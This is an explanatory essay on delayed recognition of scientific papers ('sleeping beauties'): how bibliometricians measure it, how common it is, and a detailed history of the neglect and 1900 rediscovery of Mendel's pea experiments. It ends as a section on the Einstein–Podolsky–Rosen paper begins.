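# Delayed recognition of neglected scientific ideas and what enables their revival

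## What delayed recognition is and how it is measured

Delayed recognition occurs when researchers make little use of a published work for years and then use or cite it widely. Citations of most papers peak within a few years of publication and then decline, but a few papers receive almost none for ten years or much longer and then a great many. In bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications and citations, such a paper is called a sleeping beauty, and the later paper that draws attention to it and starts the rise in citations is called its prince. The standard example of delayed recognition is Gregor Mendel's work on heredity in peas, which he published in the 1860s and biologists took up only around 1900.

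A paper's reading, acceptance, use and citation can each be delayed. Reading is delayed when a paper does not reach the people who could use it. Aghayeva, in *Waking up science's sleeping beauties*, names publication somewhere obscure as one common cause. Eugene Garfield founded the Science Citation Index, the first large database of who cites whom. His 1990 article *More Delayed Recognition. Part 2. From Inhibin to Scanning Electron Microscopy* includes cases in which the other three kinds of delay occur separately. Use was delayed for a method Thomas Anderson published in 1951, which preserved the three-dimensional shape of specimens for the electron microscope. By Anderson's account "everyone knew about it" from the pictures he showed at meetings, but microscopists adopted it only when the scanning electron microscope became practical. Acceptance was delayed for Raymond Ahlquist's 1948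 paper on the receptors through which adrenaline acts. One journal rejected it, it lost a prize competition, and Ahlquist attributed its neglect to ideas that pharmacologists had held since 1890.

Citations of the original paper can lag even after its idea revives. Two papers, from 1923 and 1932, proposed that the testes produce a hormone, inhibin, that acts on the pituitary gland. Attempts to repeat the experiments failed and interest lapsed. When inhibin research took off in the 1970s, citations of the 1932 paper climbed, but those of the 1923 paper, which introduced the concept, hardly moved. Late use in industry also differs from late recognition by other scientists. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) scored the delay of 852,919 papers twice, once from citations in other papers and once from citations in patents, and found a rank correlation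 of only 0.09 between the two scores.

A late rise in citations can also come about in two ways. In a recovery, someone finds the old text and uses what it says. In a reinvention, someone reaches the same idea without the old text, which is credited only afterwards. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) describes what looks like a recovery. Wayne Zachary's 1977 paper on conflict in small groups contained a map of the social ties within one group. It drew little notice until 2002, when Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman relied on that data to test a method for finding communities in networks.

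Anthony van Raan's *Sleeping Beauties in science* (2004), which introduced the name, describes the opposite case. Larry Romans published a model in supergravity, a branch of theoretical physics, in 1986, and for ten years nobody cited it. In 1995 Joseph Polchinski rediscovered the phenomenon that the model contained. A colleague then remembered Romans's paper, probably because Romans had worked at the same institute. Polchinski cited it, and 64 citations followed in four years. The citation curve is that of a perfect sleeping beauty, but on van Raan's account the phenomenon was rediscovered before anyone returned to the old paper. If most revivals are like this one, a neglected text mainly brings its author belated credit, whereas if most are like Zachary's, it saves later researchers work.

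Delayed recognition has practical relevance to AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. People in the field write research agendas that set out work they are doing or think others should do (LessWrong, *Research Agendas*). Some agendas start from assumptions that most of the field does not share, and few people pursue them. There is also growing interest in automated alignment researchers, AI agents that propose, run and report alignment research with little human direction. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, treats this as an especially important use of AI labour. Vladimir_Nesov, in *Short Timelines don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argued that even "hopelessly incomplete research agendas" could serve to direct future AI researchers. An agenda with no followers today would then be a candidate sleeping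 beauty, written in the hope that it will be taken up later, and past revivals provide evidence about whether writing such agendas is worthwhile.

### From case lists to thresholds

Garfield began with anecdotes. Mir and Ausloos (2025), in *Forsaking your own*, trace his work from a two-page note on Mendel in 1970, through a 1980 essay that introduced the term "delayed recognition", to a series in which he asked readers of his magazine *Current Contents* for examples, which he then checked against the citation index. By 1990 he counted a paper's recognition as delayed if it received ten or fewer citations a year at age ten and at least ten times as many at age twenty. About 20 of the 750 most-cited papers in the index for 1945–1988 met this rule. That share, nearly 3%, is higher than later figures because Garfield searched only among papers that had already become famous.

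Van Raan searched some 20 million articles published since 1980 and described each on three dimensions. Length of sleep is the number of years with few citations, and he tried every length from five to ten. Depth of sleep is the average number of citations a year during that period. He classed an average of at most one as deep sleep and between one and two as less deep. Awakening intensity is the citation rate over the next four years. He excluded authors' citations of their own work. Of about a million articles from 1988, 48 averaged at most one citation a year for ten years and then received more than 20 in the next four. Another 311 averaged between one and two a year for ten years before receiving more than 20 in the next four.

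From all these counts van Raan fitted an equation for the number of sleeping beauties, $N$:

$$N \sim s^{-2.7}\, c_s^{\,2.5}\, c_w^{-6.6}$$

Here $s$ is the length of sleep, $c_s$ the citations during it and $c_w$ the citations on awakening. Doubling the required $s$ reduces the number of papers by a factor of about 6.5, and doubling the required $c_w$ reduces it by a factor of nearly 100.

The number of papers that qualify as cases of delayed recognition depends heavily on the citation threshold. Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, started from 1,035,533 physics papers with at most one citation a year over their first ten years. Of these, 389 averaged at least five citations a year over the next ten. Raising the threshold to ten a year left 41 papers, raising it to 20 left seven, and raising it to 50 left none.

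### The beauty coefficient

Ke and colleagues wanted a score that needs no such bar. Write $c_t$ for the number of citations a paper receives at age $t$, with the year of publication as age 0, and let $t_m$ be the age at which the yearly number is highest. Then draw a straight line from the first year to the peak:

$$\ell_t = \frac{c_{t_m}-c_0}{t_m}\,t + c_0$$

A paper whose citations grew by the same amount every year would follow this line. The beauty coefficient, B, adds up how far the real paper falls short of it in each year up to the peak, after dividing each shortfall by that year's citations (or by 1, if there were none):

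$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{t_m} \frac{\ell_t - c_t}{\max\{1,\,c_t\}}$$

For a paper that peaks in its year of publication, B is 0 by definition.

Suppose a paper receives no citations in its first five years and 10 in its sixth. Counting the first year as age 0, the peak is at age 5, and the line from the first year to the peak rises by two citations a year.

| Age | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
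| Citations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Line | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Shortfall, after division | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 0 |

The bottom row adds up to B = 20. A paper with 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 citations reaches the same peak in the same year, but its B is 0 because it stays on the line. Because of the division, even a few early citations lower B sharply. With 0, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 10 citations, which most people would still call a late rise, B is only 6. A paper that climbs quickly and then levels off lies above the line and can have a negative B.

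If a paper has no citations before its peak, the sum reduces to $B = c_{t_m}(t_m-1)/2$. The score therefore rises with the height of the peak and the length of the wait, so a modest peak after a very long wait can give the same score as a high peak after a shorter one.

The awakening year comes from the same line. It is the age $t_a$, no later than the peak, at which the point for that year lies farthest from the line, where the distance is

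$$d_t = \frac{\left|(c_{t_m}-c_0)\,t - t_m c_t + t_m c_0\right|}{\sqrt{(c_{t_m}-c_0)^2 + t_m^2}}$$

For the first paper in the example, the distance is $|10t - 5c_t|/\sqrt{125}$, which grows from 0.89 at age 1 to 3.58 at age 4 and drops to 0 at age 5. Awakening therefore falls at age 4, the last year before citations jump. For the steadily growing paper, every distance is 0 and the formula identifies no awakening time, which is reasonable because that paper's recognition was not delayed.

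B is now a routine quantity. *SciSciNet*, an open collection of data for research on science, lists it for 52,699,363 journal articles.

### How common sleeping beauties are

Ke and colleagues computed B for 22,379,244 papers from the Web of Science, a database that covers most fields, and for 384,649 papers from the journals of the American Physical Society. The papers span more than a century, and each had at least one citation. The scores ran without a gap from about −12 to 11,600, the score of a 1906 paper on adsorption, so they did not separate sleeping beauties from ordinary papers. In the Web of Science, the top 1% starts at 33.21 and the top thousand papers at 317.93, so a score roughly ten times as high is more than 200 times as rare.

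Ke and colleagues tested whether a simple process could produce such scores by applying two null models, artificial citation histories that contain no real delayed recognition, to the physics papers. The first model took two citations at random, swapped the papers they pointed to, and repeated this many times, with the restriction that no paper may cite one from a later year. Each paper keeps its total number of citations but not their timing. The highest B in the reshuffled data was 30, whereas one paper from 1951 scores 1,722 in the real data. The reshuffled scores are low because the literature keeps growing. A later citation has more papers it could point to, so under random placement a given paper gets most of its citations early.

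The second model is based on preferential attachment, the rule that papers attract new citations in proportion to those they already have. It starts with the 182 papers of 1893–1897, adds each year's actual number of papers with realistic numbers of references, and assigns each reference to an earlier paper with a probability proportional to one plus that paper's citations so far. The resulting scores covered a much smaller range than the real ones and stopped at a clear upper limit. Reshuffled citations and preferential attachment therefore do not fully explain long sleeps followed by sharp rises. Neither test shows how common this pattern is.

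Studies seem to disagree about how rare delayed recognition is. Ke and colleagues conclude that sleeping beauties are "far from exceptional". Eleven years earlier, Glänzel and Garfield (2004), in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, had reported that only 60 of 450,000 papers from 1980, or 1.3 in 10,000, were rarely cited at first and highly cited later, and that nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years. The figure of 60 depends on the definition used. It comes from *Better Late Than Never?*, in which Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs tried several. When they required at least 100 later citations, they found 77 papers that were rarely cited for the first three years and 29 that were rarely cited for the first five. When they required at least 50 later citations and ten times the journal's average, they found 60 and 16. The *Myth* article describes papers rarely cited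 for five years, but its 60 papers come from the three-year rule. The five-year rule gives 16, or about 0.4 in 10,000.

Van Raan estimated that there were 100 to 1,000 less extreme cases a year among about a million papers, or 0.01% to 0.1%. Aghayeva quotes about 0.01% and writes that the study by Ke and colleagues raises the estimate at least 100-fold. Ke and colleagues give no such percentage. The factor probably comes from comparing their top 1% with the bottom of van Raan's range, but a top 1% contains 1% of the papers by definition. The threshold for that top 1% is also low. By the formula above, a paper with no citations before age ten and eight citations in that year scores 36, which is enough to qualify. Van Raan would have counted it only if it had received more than 20 citations in four years.

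Other searches used different methods. *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (Ye and Bornmann, 2016) classified papers by the angle of a line drawn to a late citation peak. *Identifying “hot papers” and papers with “delayed recognition” in large-scale datasets* (Bornmann, Ye and Ye, 2018) compared each paper with the yearly average for its field.

| Study | Papers searched | What counted as delayed | Found | Share |
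|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glänzel and colleagues | about 450,000, from 1980 | At most 2 citations in five years, then at least 50 and ten times the journal's average | 16 | 0.004% |
| van Raan | about 1,000,000, from 1988 | At most 10 citations in ten years, then more than 20 in four | 48 | 0.005% |
| Bornmann and colleagues | 5,371,589, from 1980–1990 | Under 0.4 of the field's average, then a late peak above 1.6 times it | 315 | 0.006% |
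| Ye and Bornmann, typical cases | 166,870, from 1980 | Late peak with more than 20 citations in four years, after at most 2 a year | 126 | 0.08% |
| Ye and Bornmann, possible cases | the same | Late peak with more than 20 citations in four years | 3,456 | 2.1% |

The range from 0.004% to 2.1% mostly reflects different cutoffs rather than disagreement over facts. Van Raan wrote in 2004 that the distribution is continuous, which is also the central finding of Ke and colleagues. Because the data have no natural gap, researchers must choose where sleeping beauties begin, and with B they make that choice at the end of the analysis instead of the start. For instance, Miura, Asatani and Sakata (2021), in *Large-scale analysis of delayed recognition using sleeping beauty and the prince*, took the most-cited 5% of papers in Scopus and called the top 1% of those by B sleeping beauties. Those percentages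 gave them 36,847 papers with scores above 72.83.

Whether a paper counts as a case of delayed recognition can depend on the measure used, as Garfield's 1980 essay on the subject shows. Mir and Ausloos found that the essay fails Garfield's own test, since it drew only four citations in its second decade. They do class it as a sleeping beauty by van Raan's criteria, because it received ten citations from other authors in 25 years and then 20 in the next four, although van Raan's lowest class in 2004 began at 21 citations. Its B is either 159.55 or 144.62, because its yearly citations peaked at 19 in both 2018 and 2023 and the formula allows for only one peak. Either score would put it well within the top 1% of the papers Ke and colleagues studied.

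Delayed recognition as a share of all papers is a poor measure of how often important ideas go unnoticed, because most papers never become important. "Myth" is a fair word for the belief that a typical uncited paper is a neglected classic, but much less so for the belief that some classics were neglected at first. Garfield's 20 in 750 is the only one of these figures calculated as a share of successful papers. It is hundreds of times higher than the strictest shares in the table, though his rule is generous, since Ahlquist's paper qualified while averaging eight citations a year.

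### What the citation record leaves out

All these measures count formal references, but researchers often use an idea without citing its source. Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, searched the full text of physics papers for phrases that refer to a single discovery and counted the papers that used the phrase without citing the work behind it. Foundational papers had on average 0.98 of these hidden citations for every ordinary one. The 1981 paper that introduced cosmological inflation had 8.8, though Meng and colleagues call the figures for single papers provisional because their method works on topics. The chance that a paper mentioning a discovery also cites its source fell by about 20% over 20 years. An idea can be in daily use while its founding paper gets few citations, so B, which is computed from those citations alone, will be a poor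 measure of both the sleep and the peak.

Fields differ in how fast they cite. In the 1980 literature, more than 80% of the biomedical papers that were ever cited were first cited within three years, compared with 60% in mathematics. A wait that is ordinary in mathematics would therefore be strange in medicine, and Ke and colleagues acknowledge that comparing B across disciplines or ages may be problematic. Miura and colleagues argue that B avoids this problem because it depends only on the shape of the curve and does not change if all the citations double, but this is true only when every year before the peak has at least one citation. For uncited years the divisor stays at 1, so changing the 10 in the worked example to 20 raises B from 20 to 40. Because sleeping beauties have many uncited years, the highest scores favour fields with long reference lists.

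They also favour recent awakenings. The number of papers a year in van Raan's database grew from 656,991 in 1980 to 1,046,839 in 2000, so there were more papers that could cite older work. Miura and colleagues found that old papers did not on average gain citations from this growth. But an old paper that becomes popular can now reach a higher peak than it could have in 1950.

Papers that never woke are the most serious omission. Of the papers published in 1980, 21.5% still had no citation by 2000. Ke and colleagues excluded almost 12.8 million uncited papers from their analysis, out of 35.2 million in the Web of Science. A search also has to cover enough years to observe both the sleep and the awakening. Van Raan allowed ten years for each and had data up to 2013, so he could include nothing published after 1994. Glänzel and colleagues did follow neglected papers forward, and found that 0.3%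 of those with no citation in their first five years had passed 15 citations by 2000, compared with 25% of all papers. But that group includes both poor work and good work that nobody had found, and citation data can't be used to separate the two. Nobody can therefore count the good ideas that are still neglected, so the chance that such an idea will eventually revive is unknown.

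## Mendel's pea experiments, 1866 to 1900

Citation counts cannot show who read a neglected paper or what later scientists took from it. Historians can partly trace both for Mendel's paper, because several of his letters survive and the three botanists who announced his results in 1900 described how they had reached them. Both claims in the familiar story are doubtful: that nobody noticed the paper for 34 years, and that three men then made the same discovery independently within a few months.

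Mendel was a friar and schoolteacher in Brünn, now Brno in the Czech Republic, who had studied physics, botany and combinatorial mathematics in Vienna. From 1856 to 1863 he crossed varieties of garden pea that differed in easily recognised characters, such as seed shape or colour, and counted the different kinds of offspring over several generations. Earlier hybridizers had mostly compared whole plants. Mendel later complained in a letter to the Munich botanist Carl Nägeli that Carl von Gärtner, the best known of them, had described his hybrids too vaguely to support any judgment. *The Birth of Genetics* (Mendel, de Vries and colleagues, 1950) includes a translation of the letter.

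### From seed counts to germ cells

In one experiment Mendel crossed peas that always produced round seeds with peas that always produced wrinkled ones. Every hybrid seed was round. He called the round character dominant and the wrinkled one, which had disappeared, recessive. He then let the plants grown from these seeds fertilise themselves, and wrinkled seeds reappeared. He counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio of 2.96 to 1.

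The round seeds looked alike but did not breed alike. When Mendel grew samples of them, about a third gave plants that produced only round seeds, while the other two thirds behaved like the original hybrids and again produced round and wrinkled seeds at about 3 to 1. The wrinkled seeds always bred true. The 3:1 ratio therefore conceals a ratio of 1:2:1. With $A$ for pure round, $a$ for pure wrinkled and $Aa$ for the hybrid form, Mendel wrote it as

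$$A + 2Aa + a$$

He explained this series by what happens in the germ cells. Suppose that a hybrid makes two kinds of pollen cell and two kinds of egg cell in equal numbers, and that each cell carries either the round character or the wrinkled one, never both. If pollen and eggs meet by chance, four combinations are equally likely:

| | Egg with $A$ | Egg with $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| Pollen with $A$ | pure round | hybrid, looks round |
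| Pollen with $a$ | hybrid, looks round | pure wrinkled |

Three of the four combinations produce round seeds, so the expected split among the 7,324 seeds in Mendel's experiment is 5,493 round and 1,831 wrinkled. His count differed from this by 19 seeds, while chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 37.

The same reasoning applies to two characters at once if each pair separates independently of the other. In a cross involving both shape and colour, Mendel counted 315 round yellow seeds, 108 round green, 101 wrinkled yellow and 32 wrinkled green. Independence predicts about 313, 104, 104 and 35.

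Mendel also had a more direct way to examine the germ cells, and he sent Nägeli seeds to try it with. The experimenter uses pollen from a plant that is hybrid for both seed shape and colour to fertilise a plant with wrinkled green seeds, which can pass on only recessive characters. The shape and colour of each resulting seed then show what its pollen cell carried. If the theory is right, all four combinations should appear equally often. Because both characters are visible in the seed itself, the experimenter can see the result within one summer.

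Modern textbooks give every plant two factors for each character, so that a pure round pea is $AA$ and a pure wrinkled one $aa$. Mendel wrote a single letter for pure plants. Moore, in *The "Rediscovery" of Mendel's Work*, suggests that he may have thought pure plants had only one such character, or may not have meant the letters to stand for physical things at all. Mendel himself proposed that characters separate in the hybrid's germ cells, but the rule that factors come in pairs in every plant is at least partly a later addition.

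### Forty reprints and a difficult plant

Mendel presented his pea experiments to the Natural Science Society of Brünn in two lectures in February and March 1865, and local newspapers reported them. The society printed the text in its proceedings in 1866 as "Experiments on Plant Hybrids". The journal was not prominent, but according to *The Mendelian and Non-Mendelian Origins of Genetics* (Gliboff, 2015), it had more than 300 subscribers and exchanges with other institutions, and major European research libraries held copies. Mendel also ordered 40 reprints and sent them to well-known scientists. *Seeds of doubt* (Bicknell, Catanach and colleagues, 2016) recounts that only Nägeli seems to have shown real interest.

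Nägeli, an authority on plant hybrids, doubted that the pure plants descended from a hybrid were really pure, and he told Mendel to regard the formulas as merely empirical. *How Mendel's Interest in Inheritance Grew out of Plant Improvement* (Van Dijk, Weissing and Ellis, 2018) quotes his private notes about the purity of these plants. He expected them to vary again sooner or later, because he thought a plant bred from a hybrid must keep some of the other parent's element. So he had understood the argument well enough to find the assumption it depended on, that the elements do not blend, and he did not believe it.

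Mendel answered in April 1867 that one of his varieties had bred true for six generations although its parents had differed in four characters. He admitted that his results were "not easily compatible with our contemporary scientific knowledge" and that publishing an isolated experiment was risky. He had given the lectures partly to get others to check the work, and as far as he knew nobody had.

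Mendel himself looked for confirmation in other plants, especially hawkweeds, wild relatives of the daisy. Moore writes that Nägeli urged him to do so. But Mendel mentioned in his first letter to Nägeli, in December 1866, that he had tried to cross hawkweeds the previous summer, so Nägeli can at most have encouraged a project already under way.

Hawkweed flowers are minute, and working on them strained Mendel's eyes for years. Bicknell and colleagues estimate that he removed the pollen-bearing parts from more than 5,000 of them. Crossing two pure varieties of pea had given uniform hybrids with varied offspring, but crossing two apparently pure hawkweeds gave varied hybrids with uniform offspring. Mendel could not have known the reason, which is that most hawkweed seeds form without fertilisation, so the seedling is a copy of its mother. In two species that have been measured, only 2.0% and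 2.4% of the seeds formed sexually after pollination. A hawkweed can therefore breed true for generations while carrying unlike factors, which become visible only when a cross succeeds.

Bicknell and colleagues see Mendel's hawkweed work as a failed attempt to verify his pea results. Van Dijk and colleagues think he chose hawkweeds on purpose as a contrasting case, in which hybrids breed true. His letters contain evidence for both views. In 1866 he already suspected that some hawkweed hybrids would have constant offspring, but in 1870 he admitted that he had wrongly expected the first generation to be uniform, as in peas. Either way, anyone who read both his papers would have learned of the rule and of a large exception to it. Mendel became abbot in 1868, and by November 1873 he was apologising to Nägeli for neglecting his plants.

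### What readers made of the paper before 1900

By 1968, the historian Robert Olby and a colleague had found eleven references to Mendel from before 1900, and more have turned up since. *Some Oddities on the Early Origins and Inspirations of Mendel's Experiments* (Mielewczik, Moll-Mielewczik and colleagues, 2022) reports one from 1869 by Johann Nepomuk Bayer, a railway official and botanist who belonged to the same society in Brünn as Mendel. In a guide to the plants of Austria, Bayer wrote that people who claimed to tell from a hybrid which parent plant had dominated deserved the greatest mistrust, and he named Mendel as his example. This is an odd reading, since Mendel had applied "dominant" to single characters, not to parents. Still, Bayer had looked at the paper within three years of its publication and thought it worth attacking.

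The most important reference to Mendel's work was in Wilhelm Focke's 1881 survey of plant hybrids, which mentioned it under peas, beans and hawkweeds. Focke noted the constant numerical relations in the peas, but otherwise found the experiments very similar to those of Thomas Knight, an English breeder who had crossed peas decades earlier. Focke could later recall only that some publication of the 1870s had directed him to Mendel. Mielewczik and colleagues propose that it was Bayer's book, because Bayer's remark is in a passage on hybrid brambles, in which Focke specialised. This is a guess, and other historians favour a book by Hermann Hoffmann, also from 1869, which discussed Mendel on several pages.

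Gliboff argues that Focke's judgment, which looks obtuse today, made sense at the time. Several breeders had already reported that one parental character "dominated" in hybrids, or that the parental forms separated again in the next generation. Others had reported the opposite. A breeder named Crampe found that the young of wild and tame rats always took after the wild parent. Johann von Fischer, who crossed colour varieties of several rodents, insisted that the young always took after the father. Mendel himself reported that crossing white-flowered and purple-red-flowered beans produced a whole range of shades. A reader who knew this literature had reason to doubt that the 3:1 ratio applied beyond peas.

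### Three botanists in 1900

The Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries published first. He had argued since 1889 that the characters of organisms consist of separate units, and had spent much of the 1890s crossing plants. In a short French paper, read in Paris on 26 March 1900, he listed eleven crosses in which the recessive character reappeared in 22% to 28% of the second generation. He explained the figures as Mendel had, by germ cells that each receive only one of the two characters, and used the words "dominant" and "recessive". He did not mention Mendel in this paper, but in a longer German version he wrote that Mendel had stated the essential propositions long ago for the special case of peas, and that people had then forgotten and misjudged them.

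De Vries maintained that he worked out the rules himself in 1896 and found Mendel's paper afterwards. Zevenhuizen (1998), in *The Hereditary Statistics of Hugo de Vries*, reports that most historians who have studied the question disbelieve him. One reason is that he later reported different ratios for the same results. Moore describes a cross between hairy and hairless campions that gave 99 hairy plants and 54 hairless. In 1897 de Vries called this two thirds to one third, which is about right, but he later presented it as three quarters to one quarter. An 80:20 split in toadflax also became 3:1. He replaced his terms "active" and "latent" with Mendel's, and he adopted the view, which he had not previously held, that a germ cell receives only one member of a pair. The usual explanation is that his friend Martinus Beijerinck sent him a reprint of Mendel's paper in early 1900.

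Some evidence favors de Vries. In 1899 he counted more than 4,000 kernels from a maize cross, and Meijer quotes a 1900 publication in which de Vries reported that about a quarter of the kernels were sugary and three quarters starchy. He therefore had a good 3:1 ratio of his own before the reprint is supposed to have arrived, and it may have led him to reinterpret his smaller, noisier counts. The journal received his German paper on 14 March, which weakens the suspicion that he named Mendel only after a rival had done so, though he could have altered the paper in proof. But nobody has produced a document from before 1900 in which de Vries derives the ratio from the separation of characters in the germ cells. Some historians had relied on a lecture plate of his poppy cross, supposedly from the 1890s, but later research dates the plate to 1904.

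De Vries's French paper reached Carl Correns in Tübingen on 21 April 1900. Correns had been crossing maize and peas to see how foreign pollen affects the seed. He wrote up his results and dated the paper the next day. One experiment gave 619 yellow and 206 green seeds in the second generation, and another gave 775 and 247. When he grew yellow seeds from the second experiment, 7 plants bred true and 14 did not, exactly the 1:2 ratio that the theory requires. He also went beyond Mendel and proposed that the characters separate in the cell nucleus.

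Correns wrote that he had first believed his result to be new, as de Vries now seemed to, and had then found that Mendel had given the same explanation in the 1860s. He later remembered that the solution had come to him "like a flash" as he lay awake one morning, and he seemed to place his reading of Mendel soon after that. Yet Gliboff cites evidence that Correns had read the paper as early as 1896 without making much of it. Meijer suspects that this first reading made no impression on him but stayed at the back of his mind. If so, Correns described the flash honestly but was mistaken about its source, though this would be very hard to prove.

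Erich Tschermak of Vienna began crossing peas in 1898 to repeat Charles Darwin's comparison of cross-fertilised and self-fertilised plants. He often found ratios near 3:1, but when he crossed hybrids back to the recessive parent, where Mendel's theory predicts equal numbers, he got 1.2:1 and 1.75:1. He offered no account of germ cells and did not use the word "segregation". Moore, like several earlier critics, concludes that Tschermak did not understand Mendel's paper. Gliboff defends him as a well-read breeder who knew how often other crosses had failed to give such ratios, and who had two poor fits in his own data. Moore and Gliboff may both be right, but Tschermak did not have the theory before he read Mendel, and his 1900 paper does not state it clearly. Mielewczik and colleagues point out that he did not work alone, since he discussed Mendel's work at length with his brother Armin, a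 physiologist.

### What the priority dispute did

Correns put Mendel's name in the title of his paper and called the rule "Mendel's law", adding that it included the law de Vries had announced. He remarked that de Vries used the same two terms as Mendel "by a strange coincidence", and noted in a postscript that de Vries's French paper had not mentioned Mendel. Correns had lost priority to de Vries, but by crediting Mendel, who had died in 1884, he denied it to de Vries as well. Meijer thinks that Correns knew his own theory differed from Mendel's in relevant respects but stressed the similarities to weaken de Vries's position.

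Moore, following the sociologist Augustine Brannigan, regards this quarrel as the main source of Mendel's fame. The quarrel explains why the law carried Mendel's name within weeks, but it explains less well why the name lasted. The Cambridge zoologist William Bateson, who did more than anyone to promote Mendel in English, had no claim to defend in the dispute. He had been making crosses with Edith Saunders, and Mendel's scheme made sense of many of their results. If the scheme had been useless to people like Bateson, the dispute over credit for it would probably have been forgotten too.

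### Why nobody took it up earlier

The journal's obscurity can explain only a little of the delay. Major libraries held Mendel's paper, leading botanists had copies, and the standard survey of its subject mentioned it. Focke's book and Liberty Hyde Bailey's 1892 American bibliography probably led some of the rediscoverers to it. However, Mendel did not promote his work. He had no students to continue it and never restated his conclusions elsewhere. Heimans (1969), in *Gregor Mendel and Hugo de Vries on the species concept*, asks why such a successful teacher did not simply show his friends and colleagues the plants in the garden.

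Unfamiliar mathematics does not convincingly explain the neglect either. The algebra amounts to multiplying out $(A+a)(A+a)$, and neither Nägeli nor Focke seems to have had trouble with it. Nägeli objected that regular numbers did not amount to a proof, and a botanist who shared that view could follow the whole calculation and remain unconvinced.

The lack of cell biology is a more likely explanation for the neglect. In 1900 Correns could point to a known type of cell division, which halves the material in the nucleus, as the likely moment when the two characters separate. Readers in 1866 knew of no such division. This fits the molecular biologist Gunther Stent's idea that a discovery is premature if simple logical steps cannot connect it to accepted knowledge. But de Vries did not refer to any such division in his French paper, and Tschermak avoided the physical question altogether, so the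 new cytology cannot have been necessary for the revival. It did help greatly from about 1902, when cytologists began to identify the factors with parts of chromosomes.

Mendel's paper seems to have been neglected mainly because its first readers had other questions. They asked how hybrids behave, whether hybrids can become new species, and what rules hold across many plants. To them, the paper was a careful study of one convenient plant. By the 1890s a few botanists were following single characters through large numbers of hybrid offspring, and they had found 3:1 ratios in their own gardens. Gliboff argues that what they needed from Mendel was the suggestion to treat these clean cases as the foundation and work outwards to the messy ones. If that is right, the paper became useful once others had independently produced the kind of data it explained.

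### Did Mendel ask the geneticists' question?

Olby and Brannigan took this argument further in 1979. They argued that Mendel's contemporaries were right to read his paper as a study of hybrids. In their view, he wanted to know whether crossing could produce new species, and he cared about the rules of inheritance only so far as they bore on that question. Geneticists later read their own science back into his paper. Moore assembles the textual evidence. Mendel's title does not include the word "heredity", and his paper contains neither "Mendel's laws" as textbooks give them nor the 9:3:3:1 ratio that students learn as his. If the revisionists are right, Mendel's paper is a poor example of delayed recognition, because the idea that became famous in 1900 was not quite the one he had published.

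Van Dijk and colleagues reply with evidence from Brünn. They found two newspaper articles of July 1861 that describe Mendel as a breeder trying to improve vegetables and flowers by artificial fertilisation. Cyrill Napp, the abbot who supported his work, had told a meeting of sheep breeders in 1837 that the real question was "what is inherited and how?" Nägeli, when he wrote to Mendel that other plants would give different results, specified that he meant the inherited characters. The newspaper articles are weaker evidence than the rest, because they show that Mendel had practical aims, which is compatible with almost any view of his theoretical ones.

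Mendel's letters are better evidence of how he understood inheritance. In 1867 he told Nägeli that the two parental characters appear in each generation "separated and unchanged", with no sign that either has taken over anything from the other. He added that any two differing characters develop independently of all other differences. These are, in substance, the laws of segregation and independent assortment. In September 1870 he reported 52 males among 203 plants and wondered whether differences between germ cells might determine a plant's sex. He doubted that the ratio meant what it did in peas, but he was applying his reasoning to a question about inheritance in general. The revisionists are right that he did not have the paired gene of later textbooks, but the geneticists of 1900 found more in his work than the ideas they brought to it.

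### Weldon's criticism

In 1902, W. F. R. Weldon, an English zoologist who studied variation statistically, published a long critique of the revived theory. He accepted Mendel's counts but denied that they applied much beyond Mendel's own peas. One of his main objections was that peas often vary continuously from yellow to green. He suspected that Mendel's two sharp classes resulted from the heavy inbreeding that had created his pure lines (Davis, 2022, *Weldon, Bateson, and the origins of genetics*). Weldon also argued that a parent's ancestry affects how strongly its characters appear in its offspring, whereas on Mendel's theory only the factors the parent itself carries should matter.

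Weldon drew his evidence from the same literature that had made Mendel's paper look unremarkable, including Crampe's and von Fischer's work on rats. Bateson answered that Crampe's wild colour was simply dominant, and he ridiculed von Fischer's claim to have a rule without exceptions. More often, he and the three botanists extended the theory to cover the exceptions. Correns proposed that some factors stay together instead of separating independently, and other researchers found that some factors mask the effects of others. In 1903 Weldon complained about how much Bateson had revised Mendel's theory.

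Weldon was right that Mendel's 1866 rules were not general, as Correns conceded in 1903. Weldon's point about continuous variation also held up in a sense, since R. A. Fisher showed in 1918 that many Mendelian factors acting together could produce it. But Weldon underestimated how well the theory could accommodate exceptions. Mendel's paper provided a starting point, and much of what became genetics was work done after 1900 to correct it.

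### Recovery or reinvention

Tschermak's work is the clearest case of recovery. He had ratios from his own pea experiments but no theory to explain them, and he took what little interpretation he had from Mendel.

De Vries's account was probably partly his own and partly derived from Mendel. He came up with the idea of separate units and made the many crosses himself, and he probably found the 3:1 ratio in maize independently. He most likely took the explanation of that ratio, and the terms he used for it, from Mendel's paper. He therefore recovered the central idea from that paper, although his own work had brought him close enough to recognise it immediately.

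Correns has the best claim to have reinvented Mendel's theory, because he understood it fully and had the data to support it. But if he read Mendel's paper in 1896, we cannot test his claim that he reached the explanation without it, and it is fairest to call his work a reinvention that the earlier reading may have prompted.

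## The Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen paper, 1935 to the 1990s

Unlike Mendel, an outsider who published in a minor journal, Albert Einstein was the best-known physicist in the world when he and his assistants Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen published a paper on quantum mechanics in *Physical Review* in May 1935. Niels Bohr, whose views dominated the interpretation of the theory, published a reply five months later. Yet hardly anyone cited Einstein's paper for decades. Redner (2005), in *Citation Statistics from 110 Years of Physical Review*, counted citations within the *Physical Review* journals and found 36 before 1980, fewer than one a year, and 456 more by June 2003. Ke and colleagues, using the Web of Science, give the paper a beauty coefficient of 2,258, the 14th highest they found, and an awakening year of 1994.

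### Two particles and an incomplete theory

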